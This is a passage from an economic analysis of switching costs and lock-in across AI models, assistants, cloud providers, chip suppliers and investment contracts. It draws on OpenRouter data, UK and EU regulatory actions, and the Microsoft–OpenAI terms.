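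This pattern could mean that moving between one developer's models is easier than switching to another developer, or that customers like that developer's models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took usage mainly from older ones, which fits either explanation. A third explanation is that each leading developer releases good models often enough to stay near the top, even as individual customers come and go.

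### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single account. Nagle and Yue studied its traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models, whose developers don't publish the parameters, processed about 80% of tokens and brought in about 96% of revenue. Weighted by usage, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones. They scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science questions.

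Some customers paid more for a model that scored worse than an open alternative. Nagle and Yue calculated that moving all such usage to open models that were both cheaper and better on the benchmarks would have cut average prices by about 70%. Across the whole market, that would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. This estimate is rough because it is extrapolated from OpenRouter, which handles only around 1% of the market. Nagle has worked with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software and published his summary of the findings.

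Nagle and Yue don't treat the whole price gap as a measure of switching costs, and the arithmetic suggests they are right. Suppose a company spends $640,000 a year on closed models and could spend $100,000 on open ones instead. At a discount rate of 10%, saving $540,000 every year is worth $5.4 million today. If switching costs were the only thing keeping the company from moving, they would have to be higher than that. Even if the company expected the price gap to last only a year, they would have to be more than about half a million dollars. Even the lower figure seems far too high for most OpenRouter customers, whose model calls already work with both kinds of model.

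Nagle and Yue list other explanations. Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in real work, such as reliability. A large supplier can give customers someone to sue if things go wrong. Some customers haven't noticed the newer models, and others wrongly believe that using an open model reveals their data to competitors. Customers could also have made some of the savings by switching to newer, cheaper closed models, which suggests that inattention was part of the problem. As with the employees' health insurance, overpaying through inattention is weak evidence of control.

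Token prices also exaggerate some cost differences between models, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 cost 70% less per token than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Taboga reports that running the same set of tests cost only 57% less with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast.

OpenRouter's traffic had changed greatly by the summer of 2026. Taboga estimates that four American laboratories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) had 23% of tokens in the week beginning 20 July. This figure is not directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's 80% for closed models, because it leaves out closed models from every other company. The closest match to their category comes from the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, who put closed models at 30.9% in June 2026, counting only tokens from models he could name and classify.

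| Source | Period | Models counted | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | All closed models | About 80% |
| Tunguz | June 2026 | Closed models, among named models | 30.9% |
| Taboga | January 2025 | Closed models from four US laboratories | 64% |
| Taboga | January 2026 | Closed models from four US laboratories | 62% |
| Taboga | July 2026 | Closed models from four US laboratories | 23% |

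The four laboratories' share fell sharply in both comparisons, but that doesn't show that customers left. Between January and July 2026, weekly usage of their closed models rose from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, while usage of all other models rose from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. Every existing customer could have stayed and used more, with new customers and new tasks accounting for the rest of the growth.

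Shares can also move back. Demirer and colleagues found that open models had 45% of OpenRouter's tokens in August 2025 and only 25% by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for programming. (Their introduction gives a lower figure, stating that the open share stayed below 30%, so the size of the swing is uncertain.)

Spending has shifted much less than tokens. In Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), open-weight models have 29% of tokens but less than 4% of spending, while Anthropic has 32% of tokens and 61% of spending. Customers seem to send large amounts of cheap work to open models and keep paying for closed ones where they think quality matters. An AI company could lose most of its share of tokens this way but little of its income.

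All these figures come from services that make switching unusually easy. The customer already has an account, a common format and a single bill, and may have chosen the service to try several models. Nagle and Yue also exclude chatbot subscriptions and fine-tuned models. The insurer's connectors, permissions and staff habits would barely show up in OpenRouter's data. Customers there can probably switch more easily than most large organisations.

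### Who has moved

The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Taboga cites CNBC's report of the move as evidence that customers can overcome switching costs when the price difference is large enough. But one success isn't enough to establish how long a typical migration takes, and companies are more likely to publicise a move that went well.

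Vercel has broader figures, although it profits when customers use many models. In July 2026, Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from 24.0% to 10.7%. A quarter of teams cut their average cost per token by more than 30%, and only one in six stayed within 5% of their starting cost. Some teams may have changed the kind of work they did, but shifts this large would be unlikely if changing models were always hard.

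Most customers still mainly use one model at a time. Demirer and colleagues also found that, among companies using AI through Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of the companies using more than one model sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, and Demirer and colleagues think these companies were mainly experimenting. Most of the popular models on Azure then came from OpenAI, so a company using two models often still relied on a single AI developer. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* finds that 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used at least two models in a month.

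A company that sends 5% of its work to a second supplier has more protection than that small share suggests, because it already has the account, security approval and recent test results that would take longest to arrange in an emergency. But it can move the other 95% only if the second supplier has enough capacity. Moonshot AI temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.

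Users can stay loyal to a model even when switching is easy. OpenRouter's study *State of AI* (2026) examines groups of users who start with a model and stay with it for a long time, and attributes their loyalty to a breakthrough in what the model could do. That may be right, but usage data alone can't show whether they stayed because they preferred the model or because switching was hard.

There is little evidence so far that AI companies have raised prices for existing customers. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price throughout their life. A supplier could still raise prices indirectly, for example by retiring a cheap model and charging more for its replacement. But in the study's Anthropic examples, new versions launched at nearly the same price as the old ones.

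### When experience ties a customer to a model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a switching cost that grows as a customer learns. An AI developer sells access to its model to a company that adapts it for an application. The company gains experience with that model, so adapting the next version costs less. A rival developer then offers another model.

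Suppose adapting an unfamiliar model costs the insurer 100, but its experience saves 20 if it stays with the same developer, so staying costs 80. The developer has also published tools and documentation, and reusing some of them with the rival's model would save the insurer 30. Switching then costs 70, and at equal fees the insurer leaves. The developer could have kept it by publishing less. If the insurer's experience saved 50 instead of 20, staying would cost 50, and the developer could publish the same tools and still keep the insurer.

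Xu and colleagues find that the developer's best strategy depends on how much experience matters. If it matters little, the developer shares everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If it matters more, the developer keeps the fee high but shares less to make switching harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee at first to encourage heavy use, through which the customer learns enough to stay. The developer can then share more without losing the customer.

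A law that forces developers to share everything can therefore backfire. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee at the start. The customer then pays more and may invest less in adapting the model. Society is worse off if this harm is greater than the customer's later gain from an easier switch. Xu and colleagues call this the "openness trap".

The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with a rival's model. In the second example, if half of the insurer's experience carried over, switching would cost 25 less, and the developer would have to share much less to keep the insurer. Much of what the insurer learns would probably carry over, such as which claims are difficult and what a good decision looks like. Its knowledge of one model's quirks is less useful elsewhere, and may lose value when the developer replaces that model,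 even if the insurer doesn't switch. The trap is therefore less likely for a company that keeps its own tests and records than for one that relies on a supplier's specialists.

### Weaker pressure for safer models

Switching costs could affect safety as well as price. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a supplier that chooses how much to spend on reducing harm, and a customer that chooses how closely to monitor the product. The customer's monitoring can produce evidence that leads to a penalty for the supplier. Evidence also helps the customer recover part of its loss, but only a fraction

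δ / (1 + s)

where s is the switching cost and δ is the fraction it could recover if leaving were free. A customer that can't credibly threaten to leave gains less from proving that something went wrong, so it monitors less. The supplier is then less likely to be penalised and spends less on preventing harm.

In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing. The table gives two of the paper's results, and its first row adds what the same equations imply with no switching cost.

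| Switching cost | Customer's monitoring | Supplier's reduction in harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 39 points | 21% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 33 points | 27% |
| 9 | 0.03 | 23 points | 37% |

Burnat and Davidson's numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the size of the effect in any real market. In their example, easier switching reduces the risk, but a substantial risk remains even when switching is free. Strong independent audits can remove the risk at any switching cost, because the supplier can then expect a penalty whether or not the customer monitors it. The customer's visible safeguards may reveal little, since the supplier always provides exactly the documentation that buyers require.

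The model assumes that a locked-in customer recovers less of its losses, which won't always be true. An insurer with a good contract, for example, could sue for its losses without changing supplier. The model also has only one supplier, so it leaves out competition to win new customers with a safer product. Its mechanism is most plausible when harm appears only after customers have built their systems around the product, and when they would rather keep a problem quiet than risk losing their supplier.

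### What an assistant remembers

For an individual, the main obstacle to leaving an AI assistant may be losing what it remembers. An assistant may know how someone likes emails written, which medicines they take and what they decided about a job two years ago. Suppose a rival would save the user five minutes a day, but explaining all this again would take ten hours. The user would spend most of those hours at the start, and would need 120 days to make up the time.

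Users may be unable to replace some of the history because they have forgotten it. Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that this gives power to the company behind the assistant. They apply Emerson's account of power as dependence to a relationship in which one side can store and combine years of conversations while the other forgets most of them. The company can choose which parts of the past to bring up. For example, if a customer disputes a decision, the company may be able to quote old conversations the customer has no copy of.

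Leaving doesn't necessarily end that imbalance, because the company may keep its records after the user loses access to them. Dorri and Zwick suggest that people may also censor themselves because they know the assistant will remember. They propose giving users equal access to the records and designing systems to forget. Their argument is conceptual, so they don't measure how often memory keeps people with an assistant they would otherwise leave.

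Users can move some of this memory with little effort by transferring a summary. Anthropic, for instance, lets new users ask their old assistant to write out what it remembers about them and then import the answer into Claude. This should work well for preferences and plain facts. The summary is less likely to capture everything the old assistant could find in the full conversations, and users may not notice what is missing until they need it. This method also works only if the old supplier keeps letting its assistant answer such requests.

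### Cheap entry into government

AI companies have offered the US government the kind of low introductory prices that the theory of switching costs predicts. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that each agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, Google offered Gemini for 47 cents, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents.

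These prices were obviously not meant to cover costs. They fit the low-fee strategy in Xu and colleagues' model, where early use builds the experience that later keeps a customer. But AI companies could also have wanted publicity, goodwill from the administration or a reputation that would help them sell to other governments. The offers alone don't show which of these motives the companies had, and a low first price doesn't prove that the next one will be high.

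An agency could take all four competing offers for less than $3, so price was no obstacle to adding a second supplier. It would still have needed staff to test the products and security officials to approve them. An agency that built all its workflows around one assistant during the cheap year would have given its supplier much more power over the price after the offers ended than one that ran several side by side.

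In March 2022 the British government launched Homes for Ukraine, which matched refugees with people who could house them. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, provided software to run the scheme and charged nothing for the first six months. The government then paid £4.5 million for a year and £5.5 million for another.

Palantir's initial free offer led to paid contracts worth about £10 million. The government had urgently needed a working system and the later contracts bought a real service, so this doesn't prove it overpaid. But once the scheme depended on Palantir's software, any competitor had to offer enough to justify moving refugees' records and retraining the people who used them.

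The housing ministry has since replaced Palantir's software with its own system, after paying for the software for years. The government was therefore not permanently tied to the company, but it had advantages, including its own software developers and a clearer idea of what the scheme needed than in the first rushed weeks. Many AI customers lack these advantages, and a small council without them might have kept paying for the software.

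### Can AI do the moving?

AI itself may make it easier to change AI providers. A coding agent can rewrite model calls, adapt prompts and rebuild connectors. It can also run the old and new systems on thousands of past claims and show staff only the claims on which the systems disagree. If the insurer's two models agree on 95% of 3,800 claims, staff need to examine only 190. At two minutes each, that takes a little over six hours, compared with about 127 hours for all 3,800. Staff would miss cases where both models made the same mistake, but those mistakes wouldn't be a reason to prefer either model.

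AI agents could do some of the work of switching providers, which is a serious objection to treating today's switching costs as permanent. The objection is strongest for work that leaves a written record, such as code, prompts and test results. But an agent can't approve its own access to a company's payment system, take the parameters of a fine-tuned closed model or release an insurer from a contract. Suppose switching would cost 150, of which 100 is technical work and 50 is approvals, training and negotiation. If AI cuts the cost of the technical work by 80%, the total falls to 70, of which approvals, training and negotiation still make up about 50.

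Cheaper software could also lead customers to build more workflows, which they would have to move if they changed provider. If each workflow costs 80% less to migrate but the insurer has five times as many, the total technical cost is unchanged, and there are more permissions to approve. The insurer can limit the work of switching by keeping its prompts, tests, training examples and customer records outside its supplier's systems. A coding agent would also need these materials to do the migration.

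## Cloud computing and the contracts that bind AI developers

An insurer that keeps its prompts, tests and records outside its AI supplier's systems probably rents storage for them from a cloud provider. AI developers rent from the same providers on a much larger scale. The three biggest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, with 28%, 21% and 14% of the world market in early 2026, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*.

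### How a cloud customer becomes tied

An *egress fee* is a cloud provider's charge for moving data out. Suppose the insurer stores a million gigabytes and the fee is 5 cents a gigabyte. Moving everything out would cost $50,000 once. If the insurer stayed but sent a tenth of its data each month to a second provider with a better fraud detector, it would pay $60,000 every year. The fee can therefore discourage using two clouds more than it discourages leaving.

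Software built on services that only one provider sells is usually harder to move than data. The insurer's programmers may have used their provider's own database and login system. Other clouds have equivalents, but these take different commands, so someone has to rewrite and retest every program that uses the old services. Staff also have to learn the new cloud.

Many companies run Microsoft software, such as Windows Server, on whichever cloud they rent. *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found that Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for such software than it charges some of its own cloud customers. If the software costs 12 through AWS and 10 through Microsoft's Azure, AWS has to make its computing 2 cheaper than Azure's to match the total price. This price gap also steers new customers, who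 have nothing to move, so it isn't really a switching cost. In most cases, customers also can't use Microsoft licences they already own on AWS or Google.

Providers also give discounts to customers who commit to spending a minimum amount. Suppose a customer buys computing with a list price of 100, and its provider takes 10% off everything as long as the customer buys at least 90 at list price. The customer pays 90. If it moved 20 of its work to a rival, it would lose the discount and pay 80 for the rest. To save the customer money, the rival would have to charge less than 10 for work with a list price of 20, a discount of more than 50%.

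Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, warned in its 2023 *Cloud services market study final report* that such discounts could push customers towards a single provider. The CMA agreed that the discounts influence where customers run their work, but concluded that in their current form they don't harm competition, because other providers can profitably compete against them. A rival that bids for all the work in the example only has to charge less than 90. If the customer's needs grow to 130, the customer can give the extra 30 to a rival and keep its discount. British spending on cloud services has grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, so rivals have a lot of new work to bid for.

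### The British investigations

Fewer than 1% of British customers change cloud provider each year, according to the CMA. Large customers often use more than one provider but spend most of their money with one. In 2024 AWS and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had between 5% and 10%.

The CMA also found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and that many customers think the costs of moving or using a second cloud outweigh the benefits. These findings suggest that the low switching rate doesn't just reflect customer satisfaction. The CMA calculated that, in this £10.5 billion market, prices 5% above those in a well-functioning market would cost British customers about £500 million a year, though this was an illustration and not an estimate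 of actual overcharging.

The investigation ended in July 2025 by recommending that the CMA's board consider giving both companies *strategic market status*, which would allow the CMA to write rules for each of them. The board chose a quicker route and accepted voluntary steps in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published in March. AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers who switch, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also agreed to build direct connections between their data centres and Google's, and to let customers and competitors ask for better *interoperability*, the ability of competing products to work together without migration.

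The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so in May it opened a separate investigation into the company's business software. On 16 October it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in five areas, including Windows, Office and security software. The CMA is not persuaded that AI will erode Microsoft's power in these areas within five years, according to The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026). The CMA has until February 2027 to make a final decision. Microsoft rejects the findings and says that customers can use all its products, including its AI assistant Copilot, alongside competing services.

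The CMA reported the same day that AWS and Microsoft had kept their promise on switching fees and were introducing AI tools to automate some of the technical work of switching. It still wants them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds. In The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*, a Microsoft spokesperson welcomed the CMA's "acknowledgement" that the company's position in cloud doesn't justify designation. The CMA had not concluded that, and said it would keep a full cloud investigation under review and publish another update in spring 2027. By then it may be clear whether more than 1% of customers are switching, which would be better evidence than new features.

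### The European case against AWS and Azure

The European Commission opened three investigations of its own on 18 November 2025. Two concern whether AWS and Azure should count as *gatekeepers* under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. According to *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), neither service meets the law's numerical thresholds, so the Commission has to justify the label on other grounds. The third concerns whether the law's existing obligations suit cloud services, since the EU has so far applied them to services such as search engines and app stores.

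On 25 June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are gatekeepers. Its reasons, set out in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), include large and entrenched user bases, high switching costs and years of leading the market. It also found that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud. Less than a year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in that choice, though it expected the role to grow. The two regulators examined somewhat different markets, but their findings differ in the direction the CMA predicted. If AI's role has in fact grown, a company that wants a particular AI model may end up using that model's cloud provider for everything else.

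The Commission had not made its final decision by the end of November. Two people with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that it would designate both services, probably within weeks, and add new conditions to the law's usual obligations. The usual obligations include limits on *self-preferencing*, where a company favours its own products, and requirements for interoperability and data portability. The companies would have six months to comply.

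AWS argues that competition in Europe is healthy and that the new obligations would overlap with existing rules. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud. Microsoft's complaint supports examining Google more than it supports leaving Azure alone, because AWS has 30% of the European market and Azure has 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. AWS's argument about overlapping rules is stronger, because the EU already has a law about switching between clouds.

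### What the EU Data Act changes

The EU Data Act lets a cloud customer move to another provider or to its own machines, with a required notice period of no more than two months. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, so switching can take about three months, according to PYMNTS. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

That ban covers customers who are leaving, but those who use two clouds at once may still be charged what the transfers cost the provider. According to TechRound, Google has dropped these charges for some customers, while Microsoft charges at cost. The distinction between leaving and using two clouds matters to the insurer that sends data to a second provider every month, because its annual bill for transfers was larger than the one-off fee for leaving.

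The Act also allows early-termination penalties if they are proportionate and the provider explains them clearly. Suppose the insurer has promised to spend $1 million a year for three years and wants to leave after one. The Act saves it the $50,000 egress fee, but up to $2 million of committed spending could still be in dispute. *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that it is unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand that the provider transfer its data. In the second case, a customer could take its data to a new provider and still owe the old one for the rest of the term.

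The Commission has proposed amending the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would exempt custom-made services from most of the switching rules if the contract dates from 12 September 2025 or earlier. A service counts as custom-made if the provider has adapted most of its features to one customer's needs, according to a document from the Council of the EU. Basic infrastructure would not qualify, and the ban on switching charges would still apply to exempt services, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains. The exemption would save providers from renegotiating old contracts, but customers with heavily adapted services find it hardest to leave. In June 2026 the Council and the European Parliament still had different positions on the changes, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

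### How investment ties a developer to a cloud

An AI developer needs enormous amounts of computing power before it has much to sell. In exchange, it can offer a cloud company shares, part of its future revenue and the use of its models. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on three partnerships of this kind: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic.

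Much of the money invested in these partnerships returned to the investor. Suppose a cloud company pays 10 for shares in a developer, which promises to spend 8 of it on the investor's cloud. If that computing costs the investor 5 to supply, it has paid only 7 in total for shares priced at 10. The developer has 2 in cash to use freely and 8 that it must spend on the investor's cloud.

The other terms that the staff described reinforce this one. A revenue share pays the investor even when the developer's customers use another cloud. Exclusivity can stop the developer from buying computing elsewhere or selling its models through a competitor. Rights to the models let the investor build its own products on them. A developer that fell out with its investor could therefore have to compete with products built on its own models while still paying the investor for computing.

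The staff warned that the partnerships could raise developers' switching costs, make it harder for others to get computing power and skilled engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

Anthropic has some protection because two of its investors, Amazon and Google, compete with each other, whereas OpenAI started with a single partner. If Amazon's terms get worse, Anthropic can use Google's cloud, or vice versa. In November 2025 it also agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which was investing in it too, and it now rents computing from SpaceX.

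### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In return, it became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI could run only on Azure, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The companies have since revised these terms several times, and Microsoft's total investment has passed $13 billion.

| Date | Where OpenAI can get computing | Other main terms |
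|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Azure only | Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes exclusive supplier to businesses |
| January 2023 | Azure only | Microsoft makes a much larger investment |
| January 2025 | Other clouds, but Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | Microsoft keeps its exclusive rights to sell access to the models |
| October 2025 | Any cloud | OpenAI commits to buying another $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI and can use its models until 2032 |
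| 2026 | Any cloud | The revenue share runs until 2030 with a cap; Microsoft gives up exclusive access |

The first big change came when OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, and Microsoft settled for *first refusal*, the right to supply any new capacity before OpenAI went elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October, after almost a year of difficult negotiations. In exchange, OpenAI promised to spend the $250 billion.

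Microsoft seems to have replaced exclusivity with a purchase commitment. OpenAI can now buy from any supplier, but it has already promised a huge part of its budget to Microsoft. The new terms still give OpenAI more freedom than the old ones, because it no longer has to wait for Azure if a competitor has chips available sooner.

OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed this. An agreement in April 2026 extended the payments to 2030 but capped them, according to appgefahren's *Microsoft*. The cap matters for a fast-growing company like OpenAI, which will owe Microsoft no share of further revenue once it reaches the cap. By late July, Microsoft had also given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, as Malik reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026). OpenAI now sells its models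 through Amazon's cloud too.

### Take-or-pay contracts and the debt behind them

Under a *take-or-pay contract*, the buyer pays for a fixed amount whether or not it uses it. Suppose a developer agrees to pay 100 a year for computing for five years, and after two years a rival offers the same computing for 50 a year. The developer still owes the first supplier 100 a year, so switching would raise its annual bill to 150. It would switch only if the rival's service were worth at least 50 a year more to it. The contract discourages switching less as it nears its end, because the developer owes 500 at the start and only 100 at the beginning of the last year.

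In return, the developer gets a fixed price and a secure supply of chips. If computing becomes scarce and the market price rises to 150, the developer still pays 100. If it couldn't be sure of having enough chips next year, it might also be unable to plan its next model.

Suppliers want these contracts partly because lenders do. Suppose a company builds a data centre for 100 and borrows 80 of it at 10% interest, repaying about 21 a year for five years. If one customer has agreed to pay 30 a year and running the building costs 6, the company has about 3 left each year after repaying the lender. Without the customer's promise, repayment would depend on the future price of renting out chips that may be obsolete before the loan ends.

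The customer's promise protects the builder only if the customer can pay. If the customer runs short of money and can pay only 26 a year instead of the agreed 30, the builder has 20 left after its running costs and can't meet the loan instalment. Suing won't produce money the customer doesn't have. If nobody else would pay more than 15 for the same capacity, the builder would have to accept 26, or even 16, and hope that its lender agreed to wait. This is the printing press example with a loan added.

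Some computing contracts are very large compared with the suppliers that signed them. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's revenue of about $57 billion in its 2025 financial year. Oracle raised $18 billion by selling bonds that month. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and has borrowed heavily to buy them, got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. By September 2025 it had contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion.

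### Who depends on whom

Microsoft received about $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to September 2026, compared with $24.1 billion in the whole financial year to June. The $10 billion was almost 11% of Microsoft's total revenue of $92.3 billion. It combines the revenue share with payments for Azure, and Microsoft hasn't published the split. Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI much more than the rest of the company does. Corden, in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026), reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI.

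OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. That is only about two months of what OpenAI pays, and losing all of it would cost Microsoft less than 8% of one quarter's revenue. Losing future orders is a bigger risk for Microsoft. Even if all of the current $10 billion a quarter were going on Azure, OpenAI would need more than six years to work through a $250 billion commitment, and Microsoft has to build data centres well before the money arrives.

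A sudden break would hurt both Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns about 24% of OpenAI, so cutting off OpenAI's computing would damage its own investment as well as its sales. OpenAI has other suppliers, but probably none with tens of billions of dollars' worth of idle chips. A threat by either company to end the relationship completely would therefore be hard to believe. Yet each has obtained things that the other would rather have kept, which fits Emerson's point that equal dependence doesn't eliminate power. OpenAI has won the freedom to use other clouds and sell through them, and Microsoft has secured a large order and several years of payments.

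A smaller supplier is in a weaker position than Microsoft, which would survive OpenAI's failure and, while computing is scarce, could rent the same machines to someone else. A company like CoreWeave, with large loans and a few big customers, might fail before it found new ones. OpenAI could use this to get better terms, but it would be putting pressure on a supplier whose collapse might leave it with less computing. Lenders could lose money too, because they have no use for a data centre full of chips unless somebody wants to rent it.

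The biggest borrowers in AI are therefore less like the cotton tenant than the size of their commitments suggests. The merchant could lose one tenant without much trouble, but suppliers who have built for a single developer can't easily lose that customer. This gives the developer bargaining power just when it is least able to pay.

### Nvidia's chips and software

Much of this money goes to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Developers stay with Nvidia partly because its chips are good and partly because of CUDA, the software programmers have used to control them since 2007. Programs written directly for CUDA don't run on other companies' chips without changes. Most AI researchers use more general tools such as PyTorch, which can produce instructions for several kinds of chip, but engineers still tune the most heavily used parts of a large model for the chip it runs on.

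Most of the cost of changing chips is a fixed amount of engineering, so it matters less to large buyers. Suppose adapting the software costs 150 and a rival's chips would do the same work for 20% less. A developer that spends 1,000 a year on chips saves 200 a year and recovers the cost in nine months. One that spends 50 a year saves only 10, so it would need fifteen years and would have replaced the chips several times by then. Small companies such as the insurer can avoid the problem by renting a model that somebody else has already adapted, without needing to know which chips it runs on.

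The largest developers use chips that compete with Nvidia's. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. This reduces its dependence on Nvidia, but it can also tie Anthropic more closely to Google and Amazon, which mainly rent these chips out through their own clouds. A developer that had tuned its software for Amazon's chips would have to redo some of that work before moving to Azure, and the rework would cost far more than any egress fee.

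AMD, another chip maker, took the unusual step of using its own shares to cover a customer's switching costs. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install AMD chips that would use up to six gigawatts of power. In return, OpenAI got the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. It can buy them in stages as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price rises. The deal resembles a discount for an early customer, but OpenAI's work on AMD's software could also make the chips easier to adopt for companies that received no shares, which would help weaken Nvidia's hold on them.

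Buying from rival chip designers doesn't make a developer's supply fully independent, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Using two designers protects a developer if one raises its prices, but not if TSMC's factories stop production.

Nvidia has also supported its customers' finances. In September 2025 it agreed to buy, until 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The promise makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow money and buy more chips. It also makes Nvidia more dependent on demand for AI, because if customers disappeared, Nvidia would lose chip sales and also have to pay for CoreWeave's unused capacity.

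In 2026 Nvidia moved into distributing models by agreeing to buy Hugging Face, whose website many developers use to publish open-weight models. The purchase doesn't give Nvidia control over models that people have already downloaded. The models' licences still apply, and anyone they permit to share the files can put them on another site. Hugging Face's main software libraries are open source, so other programmers could copy them and keep developing them if they disliked Nvidia's decisions.

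Nvidia could still influence what most people do by default. It could, for instance, make new models work on its own chips on the day of release and let support for AMD's chips arrive weeks later. Each user would lose only a little by accepting this, and copying the libraries would not bring over the people who maintain them or the developers who publish there first. A competitor might start a neutral site, but it would be of little use until many of those developers had joined. AMD, Google and Amazon would each have reason to fund one if Nvidia noticeably favoured its own chips. Small delays would make the expense harder to justify, and they are also harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering problems.

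## Could these ties make concentrated power in AI last?

Most of the contracts, software and machines that now tie AI's customers and developers to their suppliers will be obsolete within ten years. For such ties to produce long-run lock-in, the same holders would have to keep their power while everything else changed. The argument that they could has five premises:

- Society comes to need AI that it can't quickly replace.
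- Only a few holders supply it.
- The alternatives stay behind, or the holders buy them.
- Courts and governments keep enforcing the holders' rights.
- The institutions that hold those rights don't decay.

All five have to be true at the same time, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Needing AI that nobody can quickly replace

A customer may be able to change supplier in a month even though a whole society can't. Suppose five suppliers each do a fifth of a country's AI work, and each has enough idle machines to do a tenth more than it does now. One customer who leaves will easily find room elsewhere. But if a whole supplier shuts down, 20% of the country's AI work has to move, and the other four suppliers have room for only 8%. The remaining 12% must wait until somebody builds more data centres.

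Going back to human workers also gets harder over time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon take over. An insurer that has let most of its claims handlers go and trains no new ones has a weaker alternative to its AI supplier each year, even if the supplier does nothing to lock it in. Firms that want to keep people in charge may also lose business to competitors that don't.

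This premise is probably the easiest of the five to accept. But the need for AI gives a particular supplier power only if few others can provide it.

### How many suppliers the market has room for

Training a leading AI model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. Suppose training costs 600 and serving each customer costs 1. A developer with 100 customers spends 7 per customer, while one with 20 customers spends 31, so the larger developer can profit at prices that would make the smaller one lose money. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards *natural monopoly*, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several.

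The same model can also check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many markets. A 2024 draft of *Market concentration implications of foundation models* adds that if AI could do any cognitive work, the market for these models "would be the entire economy". It cites an estimate that Google's Gemini cost $630 million to train, and a trend of training costs for the leading models roughly tripling every year. If that continued, training a single model would cost a trillion dollars by about 2030, which very few companies could afford.

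The later version of this work is more cautious. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe "fierce competition" among the leading developers and say only that economies of scale and scope may lead to greater concentration.

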